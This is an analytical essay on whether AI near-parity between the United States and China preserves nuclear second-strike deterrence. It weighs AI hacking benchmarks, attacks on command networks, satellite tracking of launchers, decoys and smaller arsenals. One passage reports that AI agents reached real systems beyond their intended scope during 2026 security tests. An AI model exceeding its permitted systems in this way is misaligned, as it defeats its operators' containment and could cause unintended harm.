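Other measurements give a lag of four to seven months. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. AISI agreed for short tasks, but on long cyber ranges it found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October, was still six to seven months behind, so the gap may not have kept narrowing.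 An attack on a nuclear command network would be a long operation, so seven months is probably a better guide than four.

Even so, Chinese models are improving quickly in absolute terms. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers already knew about the flaws, so this did not test whether the model could discover new ones. The test also differed from the one K3 failed in July, but the result suggests that whatever kept K3 from producing complete attacks did not hold back Chinese developers for long.

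### From never to always

After April, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, follows many practices that security specialists recommend. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for the model to find.

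On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

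OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This matters for premise 1 because a model's general ability can rise gradually while its chance of beating a particular target jumps from nothing to near certainty. Two countries a few months apart could be on opposite sides of that jump. AISI has not yet reported results for any Chinese model on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so if the lag stays at six to seven months, a Chinese open-weight model will match it around May or June 2027.

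Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing safeguards make little difference here, since a government planning a disarming strike would switch them off too. But that government would face a security team and could not count on a similar setup error.

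The AI attacks that criminals and spies have carried out so far are much less impressive. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen many more of them since September, partly because capable open models are cheap. But none of them exploited a new weakness. They work against organisations that neglect basic security, which presumably do not include those running nuclear command networks.

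### Between a company network and a launch order

Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that nuclear command and control is probably among the best-protected systems a state has. They expect states to run several networks on different frequencies and with different software, and to leave some parts barely digital. An attacker would have to disable nearly all of these networks at once.

Suppose an order to retaliate can travel over any of five independent links, and the attacker has a probability *p* of disabling each. The chance of blocking the order completely is

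*p*⁵.

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not show that a model will always succeed, because one with a true success rate of only 78 per cent would manage that one time in twenty. At 78 per cent per link, an attacker would have a 29 per cent chance of blocking all five links. A 95 per cent chance of blocking all five would require a 99 per cent chance on each. If the links shared the same software, one flaw might disable them all, so a state has good reason to use different software on each.

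An attacker also could not rehearse on the real command network, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 attempts at Zero Energy and a failure would have had no consequences. The attacker could practise only on a model of the network, and Winter-Levy points out that the model would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system. Better AI might help to steal that knowledge, but it could not make up for missing information about how the network is built.

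The attacker also risks discovery. An attack that must work at a chosen minute probably requires the attacker to gain access earlier and keep it. If the defender had a 3 per cent chance each month of finding an intruder in any one network, an attacker hiding in five networks for six months would have only a 40 per cent chance of staying hidden in all of them. A defender that found the intruder might disperse its forces or respond in a more dangerous way.

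AI agents may add to this risk because they do not always stay within the systems their operators intend. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. A similar accident while preparing an attack on a command network could start the crisis the attacker was trying to avoid.

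Even a successful attack on the leadership and its communications might not prevent retaliation. Britain's submarines carry sealed letters, and the Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, to allow a response after such an attack. But China may depend more than Britain on orders getting through. If Kristensen is right that China keeps most of its warheads in storage, its missile crews would need to receive and mount them before they could fire most of the force.

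Winter-Levy nevertheless calls hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control, and the area of greatest uncertainty. Command-and-control networks almost certainly contain flaws, but outsiders cannot know how serious they are. Experts also disagree on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers have the advantage for now, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. This advantage is probably greatest against nuclear forces, since few governments would let an AI agent rewrite launch software without long testing.

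Defenders are also finding flaws faster. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC noted that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. China benefits too, since anyone can install these fixes. But only China can fix the specialised software in its own command network, and it would be searching for flaws with AI several months behind the attacker's.

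### Minutes for silos, months for submarines

A cyberattack on command and control leaves every warhead intact. The victim will eventually repair its networks or find another way to send orders, so the attack is only useful if the attacker can destroy the weapons first. How long that takes depends on the weapon.

| Weapons | How long the attacker would have to block launch orders |
|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | 10 to 30 minutes, until the first warheads land |
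| Trucks in garrison, bombers at base, submarines in port | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Trucks that have dispersed | Hours or longer, until the attacker has found and hit them all |
| Submarines at sea | Until the attacker has found them all; a boat can stay submerged for months |

Delaying a nuclear response by half an hour would help an attacker greatly. If leaders need 15 minutes to assess a warning and respond, they can launch their silo-based missiles before an attacker's missiles arrive from 30 minutes away. A cyberattack that delayed the response by another 20 minutes would let the attacker's missiles hit the silos first. The attacker could then use missiles already in its own territory and would need fewer submarines near the enemy coast.

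Cutting off communications for half an hour would gain an attacker almost nothing against submarines at sea. The attacker would have to keep the submarines cut off for as long as it took to find them, and a British commander who heard nothing from home might eventually open the prime minister's letter of last resort, which may order retaliation. Hacking cannot make up for a lack of equipment to track submarines.

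A hacking advantage also makes a poor threat. Pimpale describes two ways to use a disarming capability. The leader can prepare in secret and strike without warning, or it can display the capability and hope that its rival gives in without a war. A constellation of interceptors could serve either purpose, but a hidden flaw in a command network could serve only the first, because a rival that learned of it would repair it or stop using the network. A country whose advantage lay mainly in hacking therefore could not use that advantage to extract concessions without giving it up, and would have to start a nuclear war to benefit from it.

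### Searching the data a state already has

Better intelligence analysis would help find launchers that have left their bases, a problem that hacking doesn't address. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to this task. Pictures for training a program to recognise Chinese launchers are easy to find, because many launchers have appeared in parades in Beijing.

Much of the benefit would come from speed. If the attacker knows where a truck was some time ago, it must attack every place the truck could have reached since. For a truck that can travel at speed *v* in any direction, that area after time *t* is

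π(*vt*)².

Suppose the truck can travel at 60 km per hour, analysts need an hour to find it in an image, and a warhead then takes 10 minutes to arrive. By then the truck could be anywhere within 70 km, an area of about 15,400 square kilometres. Software that found it immediately would reduce the distance to 10 km and the area to about 314 square kilometres. The attacker would need about one forty-ninth as many warheads for that truck, without launching any new satellites. Trucks mostly keep to roads, so the real areas would be smaller.

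If a radar satellite passes only about every 30 minutes, the latest image is on average 15 minutes old before analysis begins, and software cannot shorten that delay. Adding those 15 minutes to the 10-minute flight increases the area the target could be in more than sixfold, to nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If the warhead comes from the attacker's own territory and takes 30 minutes, the area is about 6,400 square kilometres. With a modest AI lead, the leader could remove most of the delay caused by slow analysts, but only more satellites would shorten the wait between images.

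Another limit is that the analysis is most useful when it is hardest to do. Trucks need tracking only after an alert has sent them out of garrison, and by then their crews will be hiding them. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could help states plan deception as well as see through it. Winter-Levy reports that Geist also thinks some of these search problems may be too hard for any computer, however advanced the AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure of that.

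The attacker also cannot tell how many weapons it has missed. A program that located 95 of 100 launchers would leave five that could still fire, and its output would not show that they existed. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had overcome every Chinese countermeasure, including those unknown to American intelligence.

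But the attacker can practise analysis, which is a big advantage over hacking. It could predict where a truck will appear and check the prediction against the next image, without the truck's crew knowing. After a year of this, the attacker could have good evidence of how well the program followed trucks on exercises, but it would still have little evidence about trucks whose crews expected to be attacked, or about trucks it had never seen.

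### An advantage the rival cannot see

Winter-Levy warns that rivals might not notice such gains, just as the Soviet Union did not realise how easily the US Navy could follow its submarines until a spy told it.

China could find out without a spy how well American software can spot its launchers if its own AI were nearly as good. It could buy commercial satellite images of its territory and see how many launchers its software found. If its AI were six months behind, China would learn about six months late what American software could do with the same images. American military satellites may produce better images than China can buy, so the launchers could still be easier to find than the test suggested. A country far behind in AI would learn much less from the test.

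The follower still has to respond after it finds out about the leader's new capability. As with hardware, it is exposed for its lag plus the time it needs for a countermeasure, minus the time the leader needs to put the capability into service. If the leader needs three months and China needs six to cover its roads with mesh, China is exposed for three months longer than its lag.

| Lag | Exposure if China waits for proof | Exposure if the leader needs 18 months |
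|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | None |
| 6 months | 9 months | None |
| 12 months | 15 months | None |
| 24 months | 27 months | 12 months |

Shortening the lag reduces the danger, but even perfect parity does not remove it if the leader can use its software in three months. The follower can protect itself by covering the roads before it has proof that it needs to, which requires no particular AI.

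The last column shows what happens if the leading country takes 18 months to trust its software, even though writing it takes only three. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to take much longer to adopt new systems than the technology requires, because they have to test them and rewrite their plans, and because a mistake would be catastrophic. He thinks the length of this delay is unknowable and will vary between governments and leaders. A cautious government would give its rival more time, while a reckless one might act on a barely tested program. For software, the leading government's caution may matter more than whether the lag is three months or nine.

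### What software would leave standing

Hacking and analysis would be most dangerous together, in a surprise attack on a country at its normal level of readiness. Hacking might delay the launch order for half an hour, and analysis of existing data could confirm that the trucks and bombers were where the attacker expected. If everything worked, a software lead of months might let existing missiles destroy most of the country's nuclear force.

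The submarines at sea would remain, because in peacetime they are the only part of the force whose position the attacker does not already know. Finding them requires new sensors and stopping their missiles requires interceptors, both of which take years to build. Software alone could not disarm a country that had even one well-hidden submarine on patrol, assuming its crew could launch without further orders or could eventually receive them. Against a country with every submarine in port, the attacker would need only the software, the missiles it already has, and the confidence to use them untested.

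China can avoid that position without catching up in AI by keeping submarines at sea and sending some of its trucks out of garrison. Lasting protection for the networks that carry launch orders is harder to achieve. Lalwani recommends that governments review their nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit. China could begin with the models it has now, but it would have to repeat the review with each new model, and American models might still find flaws that Chinese ones would miss for another six or seven months.

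## Unequal arsenals and nuclear states without advanced AI

Russia has about seven times as many nuclear warheads as China but almost no frontier AI of its own. Premise 4 of the near-parity claim is that the trailing country will use its own AI to protect its nuclear forces in time. If states stay safe this way, American AI threatens Russia more than China. Comparing the nuclear states can help settle whether near-parity in AI is necessary for mutual vulnerability, and whether it is enough.

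### Russia without frontier AI

Pimpale considers Russia mainly as a target. He expects its armed forces to avoid American and Chinese commercial AI for security reasons and to use open-source models several years behind the frontier. Evidence from 2026 suggests a shorter lag. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to ten months, depending on the test, and Russia can download them as soon as anyone else can. Its lag would reach several years only if its armed forces were slow to adopt the models or Chinese companies stopped publishing them. A shortage of chips is probably a bigger handicap, because Russia could run far fewer copies of any model than the United States could.

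*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that the United States and China will outgrow Russia rather than disarm it. In its scenario, both countries fill their territory with factories that build more factories, and Russia's influence as an energy exporter shrinks. Nuclear weapons would then be almost Russia's only source of power, and they are of little use in ordinary disputes. The essay compares this outcome to the fall of the Soviet Union, which collapsed without being defeated in battle. Russia might avoid this decline if China supplied it with chips and advanced models.

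The Soviet example supports only part of the argument. Russia kept the Soviet nuclear arsenal after the Soviet Union collapsed. Economic decline took about 15 years to bring the arsenal to the low point that Lieber and Press described in 2006, and Russia has since replaced most of its Soviet-era missiles. A country that fell behind in an AI-driven economy would probably keep its second-strike capability for years after losing most of its other power.

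Russia has been slow to adapt to new threats, however. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. This seems to be one reason Russia developed weapons that such defences cannot stop, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. It is also working on Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Burevestnik flew a claimed 14,000 km in about 15 hours in October 2025, after several catastrophic failures, and is probably still several years from deployment. A slow missile is good enough for retaliation, but a response that takes more than two decades to develop would come too late against a rival that could field a disarming capability in two to five years.

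Russia had little reason to hurry its weapons programmes, because 44 American interceptors could not have stopped its arsenal. Sanctions and the war in Ukraine have also delayed the programmes. Its new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches. In an emergency, Russia's quickest defence would be to send more of its 13 missile submarines to sea, which requires neither AI nor a new design.

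### Fearon's case that parity is unnecessary

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that mutual vulnerability would survive even if only one side had advanced AI. Fearon reasons that before 1945 a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a larger economy and army were a great advantage. A nuclear state can destroy cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. He compares the older kind of war to a wrestling match and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

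Advanced AI could give a state better drones, better targeting and a much larger economy, all of which would help in a conventional war. Fearon argues that none of these advantages would let it safely invade a nuclear-armed state unless it could also disarm that state or stop nearly every warhead.

He considers a reliable disarming strike implausible because it depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together. If *n* independent steps must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of success is

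*p*ⁿ.

If an attack depends on 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them work is 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, each step would have to work 99.99 per cent of the time. A real attacker would have spare missiles and overlapping sensors, so it could tolerate some failures, and its missile defences might stop the weapons that its strike missed. But without a test it could not know how much these precautions had improved its chances. Fearon therefore argues that even a superintelligent adviser could not give a president a reliable estimate of success.

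A rival could also get around missile defences. Fearon suggests that it might smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country, leave them on the seabed, or release underwater drones near the attacker's ports. No AI could predict a route that a commander chose by tossing a coin in private. If the oceans became transparent, missile submarines could move to large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China. Baikal would be much safer, because an attacker would need nearly 800 one-megaton depth charges to cover it and about 100 to cover Qinghai, based on Pimpale's figure for the reach of each charge.

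Fearon's argument assumes that the victim has arranged its forces well. He accepts that AI could make a strike more promising against a state that did not adapt its forces, and that the changes needed to restore its deterrent might be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a rival's port, for instance, might start a war if the rival found it. The victim also needs time to make these changes.

A state that meets these conditions does not need near-parity if it can adapt before its rival finishes building. Fearon gives good reasons to think that a state can adapt but says much less about how quickly it would, and the Russian record is not encouraging.

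### Six smaller arsenals

Fearon's main example is North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy and a population less than half of South Korea's. The example is weaker than it looks, because nobody had invaded North Korea in the half-century before its first nuclear test in 2006. Conventional missiles aimed at nearby Seoul already made an invasion very dangerous, and China had fought on North Korea's side in the 1950s.

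*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects the smaller nuclear states to be much easier to disarm than Russia or China. They have fewer warheads and fewer kinds of launcher, and some depend on a stronger neighbour, as North Korea depends on China for coal and food. We can put a rough number on the disadvantage of a small arsenal. If a state has *N* warheads and *u* of them must land to deter an attacker, the share that has to survive the attack and get past the defences is

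*u* / *N*.

The table sets *u* at ten, which is an arbitrary choice.

| State | Warheads, January 2026 | Missile submarines | Share that must get through for ten to land |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 290 | 4, of which 3 are usually in service | 3% |
| Britain | 225 | 4, with 1 always at sea | 4% |
| India | 190 | 4, of which perhaps 3 are operational | 5% |
| Pakistan | 170 | None | 6% |
| Israel | 90 | None, but other submarines may carry nuclear cruise missiles | 11% |
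| North Korea | 60 | None in service | 17% |

*Warhead and submarine figures are estimates by Kristensen and Korda.*

Russia could land ten warheads with only about 0.2 per cent of its arsenal. Where a country keeps its warheads also matters. Britain and Pakistan would need about the same share as each other, but Britain always has about 40 warheads at sea on one submarine, while Pakistan keeps all of its warheads in storage. A surprise attack would therefore be far more likely to disarm Pakistan, whatever AI either country had.

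Britain's protection is imperfect because all the nuclear weapons it has at sea are on one submarine. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that British and Chinese missile submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, where sensors might detect them. But he thinks monitoring these chokepoints would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

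Allies can partly make up for a small arsenal. Pimpale points out that an attacker might have to disable several countries' forces at once, because NATO members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and they may align their submarine patrols. If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of two submarines, it would have an 81 per cent chance of finding both. North Korea and Pakistan have no comparable arrangement.

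Weaker states can also download Chinese open-weight models and run them if they have some chips. These models are probably enough for the cheap early measures, such as checking command software for flaws and testing camouflage, but they would not be enough for a long contest against a rival that has better models and runs many more copies.

Open models would also leave nuclear arsenals unequal. India and Pakistan could have equal AI by downloading the same model on the same day, but India would still have missile submarines and Pakistan would not. Kristensen and Korda expect Pakistan's first submarine-launched nuclear missile around 2027.

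AI might make a weak state less safe. Horowitz argues that states with little confidence in their second strike, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, will be more tempted to automate warning or launch. He thinks the danger is greatest while a technology is new, when people trust it more than its performance justifies. An open model that works well for hiding launchers might be poor at telling whether a radar signal is an attack, and there is no large set of data from real nuclear attacks to train it on.

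### Equal software, unequal forces

If the AI gap between the United States and China closed tomorrow, their nuclear forces would still be very different.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
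| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Missiles those submarines can carry | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Nuclear-armed bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

*Estimates for January 2026 by Kristensen and Korda. Some Chinese silos do not yet hold missiles.*

China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, but far fewer warheads and submarines. Suppose both sides have equally good AI and equally accurate missiles. The United States would need 686 warheads to send two to each of China's silos for intercontinental missiles, which number about 343. That is about half of the roughly 1,370 warheads mounted on American missiles. China would need 800 warheads to do the same to the 400 American silos, more than its whole stockpile.

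Very accurate missiles would reduce this difference, because China could then send one warhead to each silo. That would still use 400 of its 620 warheads, and American submarines at sea could retaliate with hundreds. The United States could also mount some of its 1,930 stored warheads, now that the New START treaty, which limited how many strategic warheads the United States and Russia could deploy, has expired (February 2026). So equal AI would help the United States more as an attacker, because it has enough warheads to strike the targets the software finds.

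China's submarines do not yet make up for this. Kristensen and Korda describe them as noisy compared with current American and Russian boats, although newer versions are probably quieter. Their missiles cannot reach the mainland United States from the South China Sea. The submarines would have to sail far north, probably to the Bohai Sea, to hit even the north-western part of the mainland. Satellite images showed all six in port on 8 March 2026, four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard.

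Keeping warheads in storage may be an even bigger weakness for China. If only 34 are ready, 29 per cent would have to get through for ten to land. Mounting all of the roughly 480 warheads it has for its intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles would cut that share to about 2 per cent and help China more than catching up by a few months in AI.

The obstacle to adapting may be political. Xi Jinping has purged many senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles. Kristensen and Korda think this makes Beijing unlikely to hand warheads to the armed forces in normal times. A government that distrusts its officers may take longer to adapt than one that lacks good AI. Horowitz suggests that such governments may prefer to rely on algorithms, which would put fewer people between the leader and a launch.

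### Hiding and finding

Equal AI could help the weaker side if it improved hiding more than searching. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that AI is likely to do so. Geist's argument concerns sensor fusion, which combines readings from many sensors to work out which ones come from the same object. As Fearon summarises it, finding every launcher might be computationally intractable even for a quantum computer, and the defender can make it even harder by adding decoys.

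A simple case shows how the difficulty grows. Suppose a satellite photographs *n* identical trucks on each of *k* passes, and the analyst must work out which truck in one image is which in the next. The number of possible matchings is

(*n*!)ᵏ⁻¹,

where *n*! is the product of all the whole numbers up to *n*. For ten trucks and three passes, that is about 13 trillion. Adding ten identical decoys raises it to about 6 × 10³⁶.

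But this overstates how hard the task would be in practice. A truck that travels at 60 km per hour can't be 200 km away half an hour later, so software can rule out most matchings. The attacker doesn't need a perfect answer either, because a warhead can destroy everything within a certain area. If satellites pass often enough, each truck moves only a short way between images, which makes matching easy. Geist's argument is strongest when the attacker has few sensors and the decoys are very good.

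Decoys can also exhaust an attacker's supply of warheads. China has about 132 trucks that carry intercontinental missiles. If each had four decoys that looked and moved like it, the attacker would have 660 vehicles to hit. One warhead for each vehicle and two for each silo would take 1,346, almost all the warheads now on American missiles, even if the attacker knew exactly where everything was. The United States could raise the number on its missiles to about 2,700 by mounting its stored warheads, and China would then need 15 decoys for each truck. A decoy truck presumably costs far less than a warhead, so China could afford to keep up.

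The new silos may work the same way, since only about 100 of the 320 in China's three new fields seem to hold missiles. An attacker that could not tell which ones were loaded would have to send 640 warheads, two per silo, to destroy about 100 missiles. Kristensen and Korda list protection against a first strike among China's probable reasons for building the silos, but China may intend to fill them all.

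AI parity affects how well dummies deceive an attacker, because a defender can test both its dummy and real trucks against its own image-recognition software. A dummy that passes will probably fool an attacker whose software is no better. But the attacker can study years of images for small differences between dummies and real trucks. A dummy that travels without the usual guards or never visits a warhead store would be easy to identify.

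Equal AI probably favours a defender that keeps its weapons moving and prepares decoys before a crisis. Horowitz expects small underwater drones to struggle to follow submarines because the drones carry little power and communicate poorly through water. AI offers much less protection to weapons in known places, such as missiles in silos and submarines in port, because the attacker doesn't have to look for them.

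### How Chinese specialists see the threat

Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that China has tried for decades to build a second strike strong enough to ensure mutual vulnerability with the United States. Many Chinese experts doubt that this second strike is secure. A Brookings account of Chinese views identifies the difference in size between the two arsenals as the main challenge to stability. For a long time, China's force was so small that China could hardly count on it surviving an attack, so it protected the force by keeping its size uncertain. This works less well now that independent researchers count Chinese silos in commercial satellite images.

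AI adds to these worries. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American institute that follows Chinese military writing, Chinese experts think that AI will strengthen counterforce by finding targets, sorting data and speeding up decisions. They also think that using AI in American nuclear command systems threatens China's ability to retaliate. These experts are not calling on China to forgo such uses of AI. SIPRI (2026), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes Chinese specialists who study American advances in AI and raise concerns about the nuclear consequences while China pursues similar capabilities.

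Some Chinese commentators are more confident that China could retaliate. Liu's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* reports that Wang Xiangsui, a former colonel, credited an "underground Great Wall" of tunnels with giving China a credible second strike. He has a reason to sound confident, because deterrence depends on what rivals believe. Specialists who stress the American threat may have a different motive, which is to justify building more weapons.

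China's actions suggest that it takes the danger seriously. The Pentagon says China has at least three satellites that can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. That would leave about 26 minutes to respond to a missile launched from the United States, but only six or seven if a submarine fired from near the Chinese coast. The Rocket Force also practises launching before enemy missiles arrive. Most of these preparations would be of little use while the warheads are in storage.

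Faster reactions also raise the risk of a mistaken launch. The United States and Russia require two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, to confirm an attack before they retaliate. China seems to be building a similar system, but according to another Jamestown Foundation article, its armed forces' emphasis on speed and their attempts to fuse data from many sensors could weaken this check. If software merges satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, a single error could make both seem to confirm an attack. China's deterrent would then be harder to destroy but more likely to be launched by mistake.

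### What nine states can show

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and only two of them lead in AI. The nine differ in so many other ways that no comparison can isolate the effect of AI. China has better AI than Russia, but it also has fewer warheads, noisier submarines and a different relationship with the United States. Horowitz says nobody yet has the evidence to measure how AI affects nuclear stability.

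Even a few counterexamples would count against the claim that mutual vulnerability requires near-parity in AI. If the claim were true, a state without near-parity should lose its second strike once its rival had advanced AI. Russia has kept its second strike so far, but this is weak evidence against the claim because the United States has not had very capable AI for the two to five years that Pimpale thinks it would take to build a disarming capability. Russia will be a better test in the early 2030s if it still has little AI of its own and the United States has tried to build such a capability.

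There is better evidence that near-parity in AI is not enough to preserve mutual vulnerability. On 8 March 2026, China was only months behind the United States in AI, but all its missile submarines were in port and most of its warheads were probably in storage. Equal AI would not have made those submarines harder to find.
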